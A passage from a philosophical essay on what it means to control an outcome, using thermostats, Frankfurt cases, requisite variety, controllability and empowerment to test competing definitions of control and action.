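When we test an agent's control, we can vary her surroundings or her own condition. An amateur darts player may do well in his own pub with his own darts but badly elsewhere, while a professional does well almost anywhere. Shepherd calls control *wide* if we measure it across varying surroundings and *narrow* if we hold the surroundings fixed and vary only the agent's condition. He also distinguishes *hot* control, when fears or desires interfere, from *cold* control, when they don't. In another of his examples,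 a basketball player named Nic makes 91 per cent of his free throws but misses with the game at stake and the crowd screaming. The week before, he also missed two shots that would have won games, so his overall percentage may be a poor guide to his hot control.

In his later book, Shepherd resists combining these figures into one. An agent might have a degree of control of 0.8 across one set of circumstances, 0.7 across another and 0.26 across a third, and an average would hide the reasons for the differences. So we can't always say which of two controllers has more control. One thermostat might keep a room comfortable on 99 per cent of ordinary winter days but fail in extreme cold, while another might do so on 90 per cent of days, whatever the weather.

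A success rate includes successes that would have happened anyway. If we count only how often people get what they are trying for, a tenant of the dummy room who regularly sets the useless dial to 20 has a degree of control of 0.95. Shepherd can reply that a success must be an exercise of the agent's causal powers, and that the central plant warmed the room, but this reply relies on the requirement that the outcome come about through the controller's action. A success rate can therefore supplement the two conditions but not replace them.

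### Deviant causation

An intention can cause what the agent intended, but in the wrong way. Philosophers call this *deviant causation*. In an example from Alfred Mele, a philosopher intends to knock over a glass to distract a commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes uncontrollably and knocks the glass over. In an example from Donald Davidson, Jones tries to shoot a man and misses badly, but the noise frightens a herd of pigs, which trample the man. The first case goes wrong between the intention and the movement, and the second after the movement.

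Asking whether the intention made a difference does not solve the problem. Erasmus Mayr imagines two people who intend to wiggle their ears. One has the ability, though he can only wiggle them or keep them still. The other lacks it, but this time his intention sets off a freak process that moves his ears. Neither person's ears would have moved without the intention. Shepherd replies that we have to look at more occasions, since only the first person could do it again.

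He develops this reply into a test with three requirements. An agent's plan causes her behaviour non-deviantly if

1. the behaviour matches the plan about as closely as is normal for her in circumstances like these;
2. the causal route is one that leads to a match this close often enough when she takes it;
3. the plan is among the causes.

Uncontrollable shaking seldom knocks over the right glass, and frightened pigs hardly ever trample the right man, so both cases fail the second requirement.

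The earlier paper stated this requirement differently. The route had to be one normally responsible for the agent's successes, which would have been too generous on its own. If Frankie could only hit a home run by swinging blindly, blind swings would be responsible for all his home runs, even though they almost always fail. The earlier account ruled him out only by its other requirement, that the success be within his normal range.

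The book is also stricter about which circumstances to use. Tormund, one of its examples, is anxious but well rested. His success looks like a fluke compared with other occasions when he was anxious, but normal compared with other occasions when he was well rested. To judge a particular success, we have to start from the actual circumstances, including both his anxiety and his rest, and then consider how they might have varied.

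The test gives an odd result when success is very easy. Suppose an angel is balanced on the head of a pin, under a curse that turns its intentions into random movements. The angel intends to fall, and any movement will make it fall. Shepherd accepts that the intention causes the fall non-deviantly, because sometimes a plan is easy to carry out. Similarly, if the tenant's dial were so worn that any knock sent it to 20, stumbling would reliably warm the room, and only the third requirement would prevent her stumble from counting as an exercise of control.

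Rare success is a harder case. If somebody succeeds 4 per cent of the time and her hits and misses follow the same causal route, Shepherd says that the plan causes both non-deviantly and that the hits are partly luck. But then we have to judge Frankie's home run differently from a good batter's, although even good batters hit home runs in only a small share of their turns at bat. No fixed percentage could define "often enough" for every case. It seems better to measure the contingency, which is how much more often the good batter's swing succeeds than a blind swing would.

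Shepherd's account also implies, surprisingly, that a miss can show as much control as a hit. Suppose Dwight makes half his free throws, and nothing relevant distinguishes the causes of his hits from those of his misses. Shepherd concludes that Dwight exercises no more control when the ball goes in, because the difference is only noise. A lucky bounce doesn't add control either, so a shot that hits the back of the rim and bounces in may show less control than one that nearly drops in cleanly but rolls out.

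### Control as probability

Stephen Kearns of Florida State University proposes a shorter definition in *Control*, a one-page poster. He writes that an agent controls a state of affairs to degree N if and only if the agent's pro-attitudes non-deviantly cause it and make it probable to degree N. Pro-attitudes are states such as wanting and intending. For example, a tightrope walker's intention to cross the rope causes her to cross it and makes it likely that she will.

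Kearns distinguishes three ways control over an object can vary. *Effectiveness* is reliability, *fineness* is how precisely the agent can adjust the object, and *extent* is how many states of affairs about it she controls. A heating system with only an on-off switch might be very effective at keeping a room from freezing but offer little fineness.

His definition applies only to states of affairs that the agent's attitudes have caused. When Nic misses, the ball does not go in, so his intention cannot have caused it to go in. He therefore did not control the ball's going in to any degree, despite his 91 per cent record. He may still have controlled something else, such as whether the ball went towards the basket.

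| Case | The two conditions | Dennett | Shepherd | Kearns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tenant stumbles and the room reaches 20 degrees | Met, if a stumble is an action | She has control, since she can use the dial | Not an exercise of control, since she had no plan | No control, since no attitude of hers caused it |
| Frankie hits a home run | Met | He lacks control of the ball | He has almost no control over hitting home runs, and did not exercise any | No control if the causation was deviant, otherwise very little |
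| Nic misses a free throw | Action condition fails, since the ball did not go in | He has control, if being able to do it usually is enough | He has a high degree of cold control, and exercised some | He did not control the ball's going in |

Much of the disagreement in the table is between accounts of having control and accounts of exercising it. The more serious difference is about Nic. His record matters more than his miss when we are deciding whom to trust with the next free throw, but if we are asking what he brought about tonight, it is hard to say that he controlled an outcome that did not happen.

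Kearns leaves several questions open, including what makes causation deviant, how an agent makes something probable, and whether control requires the ability to do otherwise. The answer to the second question affects the value of N. If a tenant ran the boiler by hand as reliably as the working thermostat does, N could be her success rate, 0.95, or the difference she made, 0.85.

### Gordon and plex

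In an online discussion about whether people can control how others perceive them, a commenter called Gordon reserved the word "control" for the highest degree, certainty. For him, to control something is to determine its behaviour. You can predict how somebody will respond to you and choose your words accordingly, but you have only influence because you cannot fully determine the response. When someone asked whether anything controls anything on this view, Gordon said no. He thought the idea of control rested on a confusion about causality, though he allowed that it is usually useful to talk as if we control our own actions.

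Another participant objected that he could control how people saw him by choosing whether to shout racial slurs at them. In Kearns's terms, this control would be very effective but not at all fine. Gordon had a better point about fineness. He argued against writing long, anxious messages in the hope of producing an exact impression, because he doubted that anyone's model of another person is precise enough for that. One can accept this advice and still believe that control exists.

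A commenter called plex agreed that control in Gordon's sense is a confused idea, but took this as a reason to give the word a more useful meaning. For plex, control is influence that continues even if its source pushes in another direction. If you suggest an evening out to a friend and drop the idea when he seems reluctant, you are only influencing him. If you are determined to get him out and keep finding new ways to do it when he resists, you are trying to control whether he goes.

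The polite suggestion can meet both conditions of the two-condition definition. Your friend might have stayed at home, and without your suggestion he would have. The definition from plex is narrower because it also depends on what you would have done if he had resisted. The winter thermostat meets this extra requirement because it keeps heating the room when frost cools it. The persistence must also usually work, since someone can keep trying forever without succeeding.

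### Requisite variety

In the same discussion, plex guessed that people who study cybernetics, the general theory of control and communication, already had good definitions of this sort. Their definitions do tend to refer to a range of circumstances. Winning's *Open-Ended Control vs. Closed-Ended Control* cites a 2018 definition under which the parts of a control system can produce the desired response despite outside disturbances.

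These definitions also cover devices without plans or attitudes. Winning distinguishes selecting a means because it is appropriate from selecting one that happens to be appropriate. A thermostat doesn't consider what is appropriate, but its fixed rule repeatedly gives the right response to cold air, whereas the stumble gave the right setting once.

W. Ross Ashby's *law of requisite variety*, from 1956, says how many responses a controller needs. Suppose a disturbance takes one of the values 0, 1, 2 and 3. The controller sees it and chooses a response, and

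outcome = (disturbance + response) mod 4,

which means that we add the two numbers and subtract 4 if the total is 4 or more.

| Disturbance | Response 0 | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

If the controller can only give response 0, all four outcomes remain possible. If it can give 0 or 1, it can reduce them to two by answering disturbances 0 and 1 so that the outcome is 1, and disturbances 2 and 3 so that the outcome is 3. It cannot do better, because each response produces a given outcome for only one disturbance. With all four responses, it can choose any outcome and produce it every time.

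In general, if there are D disturbances and R responses, and each response turns different disturbances into different outcomes, the controller cannot reduce the number of outcomes below D/R. In bits, the variety that remains is at least

log₂D − log₂R.

With four disturbances and two responses, this is 2 − 1 = 1 bit, or two outcomes.

Now suppose the disturbance is always 1 and the controller is stuck on response 3. The outcome is always 0, because (1 + 3) mod 4 = 0. If 0 is the desired outcome, the controller succeeds every time. It may even meet the two conditions if we count response 0 as doing nothing, since response 0 would have produced an outcome of 1. But with only one disturbance, there is no variety to reduce and so nothing to regulate. Like the dial after the stumble, the stuck controller has the right setting for the only circumstances we have seen. If the disturbance changed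 to 2, the controller would still give response 3, and the outcome would be 1.

### Controllability

Rudolf Kalman introduced the engineering concept of *controllability* around 1960. A system is controllable if, from any starting state, some input can take it to any other state in a finite time. Like Dennett's definition, this one requires that different goals be reachable, but it also requires that they be reachable from different starting points.

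As an example, take a cup of tea on a windowsill and a motorised blind above it. Let x₁ be how much warmer the tea is than the room, x₂ the height of the blind and u the speed of the motor. Ignoring any effect of sunlight,

x₁′ = −x₁

x₂′ = u,

where the prime marks a rate of change. Kalman's test for such a system writes it as x′ = Ax + Bu and forms a matrix from the columns B and AB. The system is controllable if the rank of this matrix, the number of independent directions its columns cover, equals the number of variables. Here B is (0, 1) and AB is (0, 0), so the rank is 1. There are two variables, so the system fails the test.

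It fails because the motor has no effect on the tea. Yet x₁(t) = x₁(0)e^(−t), so after five units of time the difference is less than 1 per cent of its initial value, and it keeps shrinking towards zero. Someone who wants the tea to cool to room temperature will get as close to that as she likes without controlling it. Engineers call a system like this *stabilisable* because the part that the input cannot influence settles down by itself, and stabilisability is enough for many of their purposes.

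A system that passes the test can be brought to any state, but it can't always be kept there. For example, a car passes if its driver can choose its acceleration, so she can bring it to any position at any speed. She can pass a lamp post at 50 kilometres per hour, but she can't stay beside it at that speed. The test also assumes unlimited inputs, and it shows only that a suitable input exists, not that the driver knows what it is.

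*Physical limits of inference* (2007) defines a stricter relation for devices in general. A device *semi-controls* a quantity if, for each value the quantity can take, some setting of the device guarantees that value. This is close to Gordon's standard because the setting must work in every possible circumstance. A boiler that fails when somebody opens all the windows would not semi-control the temperature. Full control also requires the device to give correct answers to yes-or-no questions about the quantity, and the paper proves that no device can fully control itself.

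If a quantity had only one possible value, every device would semi-control it, because the quantity would have that value whatever the device's setting. To prevent this, the definition must require at least two possible values, which is the openness condition.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a graded measure they called *empowerment*, which is the *channel capacity* from an agent's actions to later states. Channel capacity usually means the greatest amount of information that a sender can get through a telephone line or a radio link. Here the action is the message sent, and the later state is what arrives. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) defines the receiver as the agent's own later observation, so that empowerment measures how much the agent could learn about its actions from what it later observes.

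If A is the action, S′ the later state and s the present state, empowerment is

E(s) = max I(A; S′ | s),

where the maximum is over all the ways of choosing A at random. The quantity I is the *mutual information*, the number of bits by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits it into two parts:

I(A; S′ | s) = H(S′ | s) − H(S′ | A, s).

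An agent has high empowerment only when it could end up in many different states and each action has a predictable result. Being in a chaotic place where anything might happen therefore doesn't help.

Empowerment is zero when the outcome is foregone. If every action leads to the same probabilities, we learn nothing about the result from knowing the action, however the agent chooses. Empowerment is positive exactly when at least two actions lead to different probabilities, which is the openness condition as adjusted for chance.

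When each sequence of actions has only one possible result, empowerment simplifies to the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (2026) gives a version of an earlier proof of this. If the winter thermostat could leave its room at 6, 20 or 26 degrees by morning, its empowerment would be log₂3, or about 1.6 bits. The dummy can reach only one temperature, so its empowerment is log₂1 = 0. On the mild day, a working thermostat that could leave the room at 20 or heat it to 26 has 1 bit even if the boiler never starts, because empowerment measures the control an agent has, whether or not the agent uses it.

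Chance lowers channel capacity quickly. In the committee of three, the contingency between Ann's vote and the result is 1/2, but the capacity of the channel from her vote to the result is only about 0.19 bits. Capacity also doesn't depend on whether Ann's vote helps or hurts the side she votes for, so it would not change if the clerk swapped her "yes" and "no" votes.

Other work from 2026 adapts the measure to particular kinds of system:

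- *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) treats empowerment as a measure of difference-making and counts only the sequences of actions that an agent can afford. A thermostat with no gas for the boiler would lose its empowerment under this rule, even though its switch still worked.
- *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) lets us choose which parts of the future state matter. For the motorised blind, empowerment over the height of the blind is positive, while empowerment over the temperature of the tea is zero.
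- *C-STEP* (2026) deals with quantities that vary continuously, where an agent might otherwise have infinitely many distinguishable results to choose from. It adds a little random noise and argues that the amount of noise does not affect which states have the highest empowerment.

The original measure is *open-loop*, meaning the agent fixes the whole sequence of actions in advance. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), which studies a person acting alongside a robot, instead uses a *closed-loop* version, because the person can watch what happens and adjust. In Ashby's example, if all four disturbances are equally likely and the controller has to choose its response before seeing which one occurs, every response leaves all four outcomes equally likely, so its empowerment is zero. If it sees the disturbance first, it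 can produce any of the four outcomes, and its empowerment is 2 bits.

Calculating empowerment can also require a lot of computation. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out that the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. A device that can switch a boiler on or off once an hour has 2²⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible sequences for a single day, and each further hour doubles the number.

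Empowerment still cannot distinguish the stumble from a deliberate choice, because it depends on what an agent could do, not on what the agent wants or knows. Suppose the dial has 17 settings, from 12 to 28 degrees, and the room reliably reaches the chosen temperature. Anyone who can turn the dial has log₂17, or about 4.1, bits of empowerment. If the numbers were rubbed off, a new tenant would still have 4.1 bits, although she would have only a one in 17 chance of choosing 20 degrees on her first try.

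## What counts as action by the controller

The action condition depends on what counts as an action, and in several cases our everyday idea of action gives no clear answer. A tenant who turns an unmarked dial acts, even when guessing. It is less clear whether a nail does anything when it holds a picture on the wall, although the picture would fall without it.

### Holding and pushing back

In 2009 Kennaway contrasted control systems with nails. A nail holds something down passively, whereas a control system draws on a source of energy and pushes back as hard as it needs to, up to the limit of its strength. One commenter thought gravity was just as much a control system, because it minimises potential energy. A marble pushed up the side of a bowl, for example, rolls back and comes to rest at the bottom. Another commenter mentioned a weight hanging from a spring. The spring's pull is proportional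 to the distance from the resting position, just as a proportional controller's output is proportional to the error, so the formula does not distinguish the spring from the controller.

A controller acts when the energy for the correction comes from a source other than the disturbance. Someone who pushes a 5-gram marble 2 centimetres up the side of a bowl does about a thousandth of a joule of work, and the marble returns using only that energy. A thermostat's switch uses very little power, but it can start a boiler that supplies 20 kilowatts, and none of that heat comes from the draught that cooled the room. The energy source also affects how each system responds to a lasting disturbance. If we keep pushing the marble gently, it rests a little way up the side for as long as we push. A controller with an integral term can bring the temperature back to exactly the reference value while the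 draught continues, because the fuel provides the heat to offset it.

But a separate source of energy is not enough to make something a controller. A candle flame burns wax and grows back after a draught has nearly put it out, yet few people would say that it controls its own height. To change that height, we have to trim the wick, which alters the fire itself, whereas we can change the temperature a thermostat maintains by turning a dial, without altering the boiler or the room.

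The nail fails the openness condition for the same reason as the storage heater with no off switch. The picture would fall without the nail, but nothing the nail can do would let it fall. A bottle cap is similar, and Daniel Filan concluded that it isn't an optimiser (*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*). Caps are a problem for Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power. If a full bottle is lying on its side, the water could be in a great many places, and only a tiny share of them are inside the bottle. By that measure, keeping the water in counts as many bits of optimisation, although the cap merely stays where somebody screwed it.

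Alex Flint's *The Ground of Optimization* (2020) avoids having to identify a controller. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) quotes his definition of an optimising system as a part of the universe that "moves predictably towards a small set of target configurations". The marble and the bowl together fit this definition, and so do the thermostat, the boiler and the room. The capped bottle does not, because water that has leaked onto the floor won't go back in.

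Kenton and colleagues object that Flint's definition doesn't identify which part of the system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint also proposed looking for *redirectability*, but they doubt this would help, since interfering with almost any part of a system changes where it ends up. We can move the marble's resting place by tilting the bowl, and change a room's temperature by turning the dial or opening a window. Flint's definition may suit other purposes, but we can't use it to determine whether the thermostat or the wall is controlling the temperature.

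Their own proposal is that an agent is a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would not adapt if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

In their main example, a mouse stands on the middle one of three squares and can go left or right. The floor is icy, so the mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the opposite side. There is cheese on the right with probability 0.9, and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

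(0.75 × 0.9) + (0.25 × 0.1) = 0.70.

If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. These chances swap if the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left, or if they make the floor so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. After enough trials to learn about either change, the mouse will start choosing left.

A thermostat fails this test. If somebody replaced the heater with a machine that cools the room, the thermostat would still switch the machine on when the room was too cold, and would leave it on as the room got colder. The thermostat responds to changes in the conditions d but not to changes in O, the relation between what it does and what happens. Its designers would have wired it differently if they had known about the cooling machine, so Kenton and colleagues consider the combination of the thermostat and the process that created it to be an agent, but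 not the thermostat alone. They take the same view of most computer programs that learn by trial and error and then stop learning.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) points out a weakness in Kenton and colleagues' method. An investigator has to label some variables as "mechanisms", which determine how the other variables depend on one another, but Kenton and colleagues don't define what makes a variable a mechanism. An investigator can write essentially the same causal model with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the version with them.

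Even without this problem, the test, which Kenton and colleagues use to define agents, would be too strict for control. A thermostat that has kept a room at 20 degrees all winter has controlled the temperature, even if it could not have coped with a heater that cooled the room instead.

| System | Restores the outcome after losing it | Uses energy that the disturbance did not supply | Has a separate setting for the target | Would adapt if its effects were reversed |
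|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nail or bottle cap | No | No | No | No |
| Marble in a bowl | Yes | No | No | No |
| Candle flame | Yes, unless it goes out | Yes | No | No |
| Thermostat with boiler | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Thermostat with boiler and designer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

It seems best to define the action condition so that it includes the thermostat and excludes the flame. On this view, a thing acts when some part of it selects one of several possible outputs and could have been set differently while everything else stayed the same. A factory-set thermostat with no dial still qualifies, since a technician could adjust its switch.

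### Ready but idle

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt describes a driver whose car is coasting downhill. The driver is satisfied with its speed and direction and may never need to intervene. Frankfurt still holds that the driver is guiding the car, because he is ready to make corrections if something goes wrong. The guidance has to be the driver's own. When the light fades, a person's pupils widen in a way that serves a purpose, but this is not an action because the person is not guiding them.

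Al is in the same position as the thermostat on the mild day. The car would have reached the bottom of the hill without him, so he fails the action condition. This is harder to accept for Al than for the thermostat, because we would blame him if he let the car run into a wall. He is also better prepared, since he can steer either way and brake, while a thermostat connected only to a boiler cannot cool the room if the sun heats it to 26 degrees.

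*Agentially Controlled Action* calls theories "mere capacity views" if they hold that being able to intervene is enough for control. In Frankfurt's version, the agent must be able to make success more likely when something threatens it. In Yair Levy's version, the agent must be able to stop or continue the movement intentionally. These theories handle some cases of deviant causation well. The philosopher whose shaking hand knocked over the glass could not have steadied it, so he did not control it. In *Action, Deviance, and Guidance*, Di Nucci (2013) recommends that philosophers stop trying to rescue causal theories from such cases and build on Frankfurt's idea of guidance instead. Di Nucci also argues that this idea is incompatible with Frankfurt's earlier and more famous cases about people who lack alternatives.

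Breathing is a counterexample to mere capacity views. Most of the time, sensors monitor the blood, mainly for carbon dioxide, and a centre in the brainstem adjusts the depth and rhythm of the breath. A person can take over at any moment, as people do before giving a speech, and the motor cortex then becomes involved. *Agentially Controlled Action* argues that this ability doesn't make ordinary breathing something she does, but mere capacity views have to count it as her action.

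Suppose the tenant of the dummy room owns a powerful electric heater that she never plugs in. She could warm the room to 26 degrees whenever she liked, but the central plant keeps it at 20. It is natural to say that she has some control over the temperature but isn't using it, and it would be odd to say that she is controlling the temperature merely because she could interfere. The same is true of a person's control over her ordinary breathing.

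Monitoring alone is not control, though Al's defenders can reply that he is doing something by watching the road. The thermostat on a mild day also monitors, by measuring the temperature and comparing it with the dial. But a thermometer registers the temperature as well as a thermostat does, and, as Kennaway pointed out, only the thermostat controls it. Monitoring does not meet the action condition either, because the car would still have reached the bottom if Al had shut his eyes on this stretch of road. Watching does keep him able to respond in time, so it preserves his control over the car, which he would exercise by steering.

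Alfred Mele suggested another reply, that a standing intention sustains the coasting while it is happening. Jing Zhu rejected this and thought such intentions might even make success less likely. It is hard to see how Al's intention could sustain the car's movement if gravity alone is enough, except by stopping him from interfering.

*Agentially Controlled Action* argues the opposite, that agents control a movement only when they intervene, and that small interventions are very common. Real drivers constantly make tiny steering adjustments, without which most cars would soon leave the road. A driver who makes these adjustments is intervening, and so meets the action condition. Our confidence that Al controls the car may come partly from imagining a real drive, which would rarely go long without needing a correction.

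The philosopher Philip Pettit applies the idea of standby control to social life and calls it *virtual control*. As Hindriks describes the theory in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control* (2021), rules explain why regularities in behaviour persist, while self-interest explains why they are resilient. For example, shopkeepers may give the right change because that is the rule, without thinking about whether it pays. If they were tempted to cheat, the prospect of losing customers would keep most of them honest.

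This distinction also applies to the mild day. The weather keeps the room at 20 degrees, but the thermostat would keep it there if a frost came. Someone who says that the heating is under control that day probably means the latter. She is right, and the action condition doesn't contradict her, because it concerns only what brought about that day's temperature. Standby control is thus one way of having control without exercising it.

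Some philosophers would deny that control requires causing anything. Baril (2020), in *A Non-Causal Account of Agential Control*, develops another of Frankfurt's ideas, that a person can want or not want a particular desire to move her. An addict, for example, may crave a drug but wish that the craving would not determine what she does. Frankfurt requires the person to actually endorse the desire. Baril thinks this leads to a regress, so he requires only a disposition to endorse it. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) reviews theories based on Frankfurt's idea of guidance, finds problems with all the versions it considers, and recommends Elizabeth Anscombe's approach instead. Even if a non-causal account is right about what makes a movement someone's action, we would still need to know whether that action warmed the room.

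Something can also act a great deal without bringing about the outcome. tsvibt imagines a house with its thermostat set to 90 degrees Fahrenheit and a window air conditioner running. The air conditioner barely changes the temperature, but the furnace works noticeably harder. He would say that the air conditioner has very little optimisation power over the temperature but some *control amplitude*, since it affects how much fuel the furnace burns.

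### The device, the designer and the tenant

We could credit a warm room to the thermostat, to the person who set its dial or to the engineer who designed it. Kennaway had claimed that a thermostat works without modelling the room or making predictions, and in 2009 some of his readers argued with him about the engineer's role. The engineer had to know that the heating should come on when the room is too cold, not when it is too hot, but the thermostat has only a switch that someone wired to work that way.

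One commenter replied that the thermostat indirectly used the designer's reasoning, like someone who succeeds by blindly following good instructions. Kennaway answered that, once a device exists, it works only by means of what the designer put into it, regardless of how the designer arrived at this. We have to examine the device to find out how it works, and designers have sometimes been wrong about their own inventions. Evolution raises the same issue. Knowing that a steady body temperature helps mammals reproduce does not tell us how their bodies maintain it.

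The commenter accepted that we can understand the mechanism without knowing its history. But the history explains why the control systems we come across tend to work, when many possible ones would not. A third participant suspected that the two agreed about everything that happens when someone designs a thermostat and switches it on, and disagreed only about a word.

The two conditions give a fairly clear answer if we specify the outcome. The thermostat meets both for tonight's temperature, so it controls the temperature of this room. The designer probably can't do anything tonight that would affect the room, even if she is still alive. But when she designed the thermostat, she could have reversed the switch, and every room with that model would have gotten colder in response to frost. She therefore controlled how those rooms respond to the weather.

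The tenant turns the dial to set the temperature at which the thermostat will hold the room. tsvibt calls this *transmission*, where X controls Z by controlling how Y controls Z, as when a general gives orders to a commander, who gives orders to privates. One of his counterexamples is a tool that speeds up software. The software does the same things as before, so the tool has not controlled what it does. Likewise, a technician who fits a quieter relay in the thermostat gains no control over the temperature.

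He also says we should not assume there is a fixed amount of control to share out. The tenant does not lose control over the temperature just because the thermostat has some. If either the dial or the switch stopped working, she might have a cold night, and we have no reason to think we could assign 60 per cent of the control to one and 40 per cent to the other.

Getting what one wants from somebody else is not enough for transmission. In *A Control Theory of Action*, Kelley describes a patient who intends to kick his leg. Unknown to him, his doctor can read minds and wants to fulfil the intention, so she taps his knee and the leg kicks. She is skilful enough that she would have made it kick even if something had got in her way. Kelley concludes that the doctor controls the kick and the patient does not, because he did not use her as a means. If he had known about her and formed the intention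 in order to get her to tap his knee, both would have controlled the kick.

Suppose a tenant shivers in a cold room until her landlord notices and turns up the central heating. If she shivers only because she is cold, the landlord alone controls the temperature, but if she shivers on purpose because she knows he is watching, she controls it too. Kelley adds that two controllers can control the same movement under different descriptions. The patient might control whether his leg kicks, while only the doctor controls how forcefully. In the winter room, the tenant controls whether the temperature is 15 or 20 degrees, and the thermostat controls when the boiler fires.

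Kelley is less sure about heating systems. On this account, to control a movement, one must aim at it, which means representing it as something to bring about, and the aim must be one's own. It is unclear whether a heating and ventilation system has aims or we just talk as if it does, and any aims it has may be its builder's. Leaving this open may be acceptable in an account of action, but we cannot use such an account to distinguish the winter thermostat from the dummy until we decide whether thermostats have aims. The number on the dial is a reference value regardless of whose aim it represents.

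### Is the definition circular?

Kelley mainly aims to explain how an action, such as a wink, differs from something that merely happens to a person, such as an eye twitch. Kelley proposes that an action is a movement that the mover controls. But the two-condition definition explains control in terms of action. If action is itself a kind of control, we seem to need each idea to explain the other.

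This isn't yet circular, because it involves control of two different things. Whether the tenant controlled the temperature depends on whether she turned the dial, and whether turning it was her action depends on whether she controlled her hand. But if we apply the two conditions to her hand, its movement would have to come about through another action, such as tensing a muscle. She would have to control that movement too, which would require yet another action, and so on without end.

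Kelley avoids the regress by defining control over a movement without mentioning action. There are three requirements:

1. The controller aims at the movement.
2. The movement would still have matched the aim if the circumstances, or the aim itself, had been slightly different.
3. The aim helps to explain this match, either mainly through facts about the controller's own mind and body or through outside means that the controller uses.

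Digestion shows why the third requirement is needed. Someone who feels his stomach rumbling may aim to digest his lunch. He will digest it, and would also have digested it in slightly different circumstances, but his aim does not help cause the digestion.

Under Kelley's account of action, the two-condition definition is not circular, but it applies only to outcomes beyond the controller's own movements and may not apply to thermostats at all. We could instead use "action" in the broad sense in which acid acts on metal. Kelley mentions this sense and sets it aside. It would cover thermostats, but also avalanches and the tenant's stumble against the dial.

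The nail and the candle suggest an account of action that lies between these two. It requires some part of the controller to select one of several outputs, and it is defined without reference to control or aims. A thermostat's switch makes such a selection when it fires the boiler, but nothing in the tenant selected the stumble. In ordinary breathing, the centre in the brainstem selects how deeply to breathe, so the breath is that centre's action and not the person's until she takes over.

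## Outcomes that would have happened anyway

A thermostat can turn on a heater and still make no difference to whether the room is warm. Suppose a room has two heaters, each with its own thermostat. The main heater keeps the room warm through a freezing night, so the backup never runs, but it would have started if the main heater had failed.

Suppose the outcome is that the room stays above 19 degrees all night. It would have stayed that warm whether or not the main heater ran, so the outcome was foregone for that heater and its contingency, ΔP, is 1 − 1 = 0. By the two-condition definition, the main heater did not control the outcome, although it supplied all the heat. The backup did not control it either, because it did nothing. So nothing controlled the temperature of a room with two working heaters. This is hard to believe, since people usually install a backup to get more control over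 the temperature.

The main heater's ΔP also depends on how reliable the backup is, even if nobody uses the backup. If the backup fails to start half the time, ΔP is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. If a mechanic repairs only the backup, so that it fails one time in 20, ΔP falls to 1 − 0.95 = 0.05.

### Black, Sally and the glacier

Philosophers have discussed such cases mainly when writing about moral responsibility. Under the *principle of alternate possibilities*, a person is morally responsible for an action only if she could have done something else. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), both sides in the debate about determinism and responsibility usually took this principle for granted until about 1970.

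In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, Frankfurt (1969) argued that the principle is false. He imagines that Jones has already decided to do something when somebody threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. If Jones forgets his decision and acts out of terror, he isn't responsible for the action. But suppose Jones acts only on his earlier decision, though he would have given in to the threat otherwise. Frankfurt thinks he is then fully responsible, because the threat did not influence him.

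A critic could object that Jones was still able to defy the threat and accept the penalty. Frankfurt therefore replaces the threat with a man called Black, who wants Jones to perform a certain action but would rather not intervene unless he has to. Black waits until Jones is about to make up his mind. If Jones is going to decide on anything else, Black will use hypnosis, a potion or direct manipulation of Jones's brain to make him choose and perform the action. Jones chooses the action for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. Jones could not have done otherwise, but everything happened as it would have without Black, so Frankfurt sees no reason to excuse Jones.

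Black is a backup for Jones's decision. In other examples the backup is for something outside the agent's mind, which makes them closer to the heater:

- John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a driving-school car with dual controls. Sally steers it to the right, which suits the instructor. If she had shown any inclination to steer elsewhere, he would have made the car go right.
- In Ravizza's "Erosion", a saboteur called Betty sets off explosives in a glacier, and the avalanche destroys an enemy camp. Unknown to her, the glacier was already breaking up. Without the explosion, ice and rock would have come loose anyway and destroyed the camp.
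- William Rowe imagines a train heading for a safe stopping point. You throw a switch that sends it down another track, where it kills a dog. If you hadn't thrown the switch, a man called Peter would have.

Sally is steering, unlike the driver who coasts downhill. But under the two conditions, she does not control the car's going right, because it would have gone right whatever she did. The instructor doesn't control it either. He could have turned the car left, so its direction was open for him, but he did nothing to make it go right.

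Ravizza used "Erosion" against a rule that Beck, in *The Direct Argument Is a Prima Facie Threat to Compatibilism*, calls Transfer NR. Under this rule, if nobody is even partly responsible for p, and nobody is even partly responsible for the fact that if p then q, then nobody is even partly responsible for q. The rule works well when a cobra bites John. If nobody is responsible for the bite, or for the fact that John dies if the cobra bites him, then nobody is responsible for his death. But in "Erosion", nobody is responsible for the fact that the glacier is breaking up, or for the fact that the camp will be destroyed if it is. The rule therefore implies that nobody is responsible for the camp's destruction, even though Betty blew up the glacier.

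Michael McKenna noticed that in the uncontroversial examples of the rule, such as the cobra, the causes never pass through a normal person's decision. Beck defends an example in which they do. An army officer sees a man on the beach who looks exactly like Jones, a soldier who has called in sick, and reprimands Jones the next day. If the officer is to blame neither for his belief nor for its leading him to reprimand Jones, it is hard to see how he could be to blame for the reprimand. This example, like the cobra, has only one route to the result, whereas in "Erosion" Betty took one route while a backup guaranteed the same result. The rule seems to fail because of the backup, more than because a person is involved.

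### Guidance and regulative control

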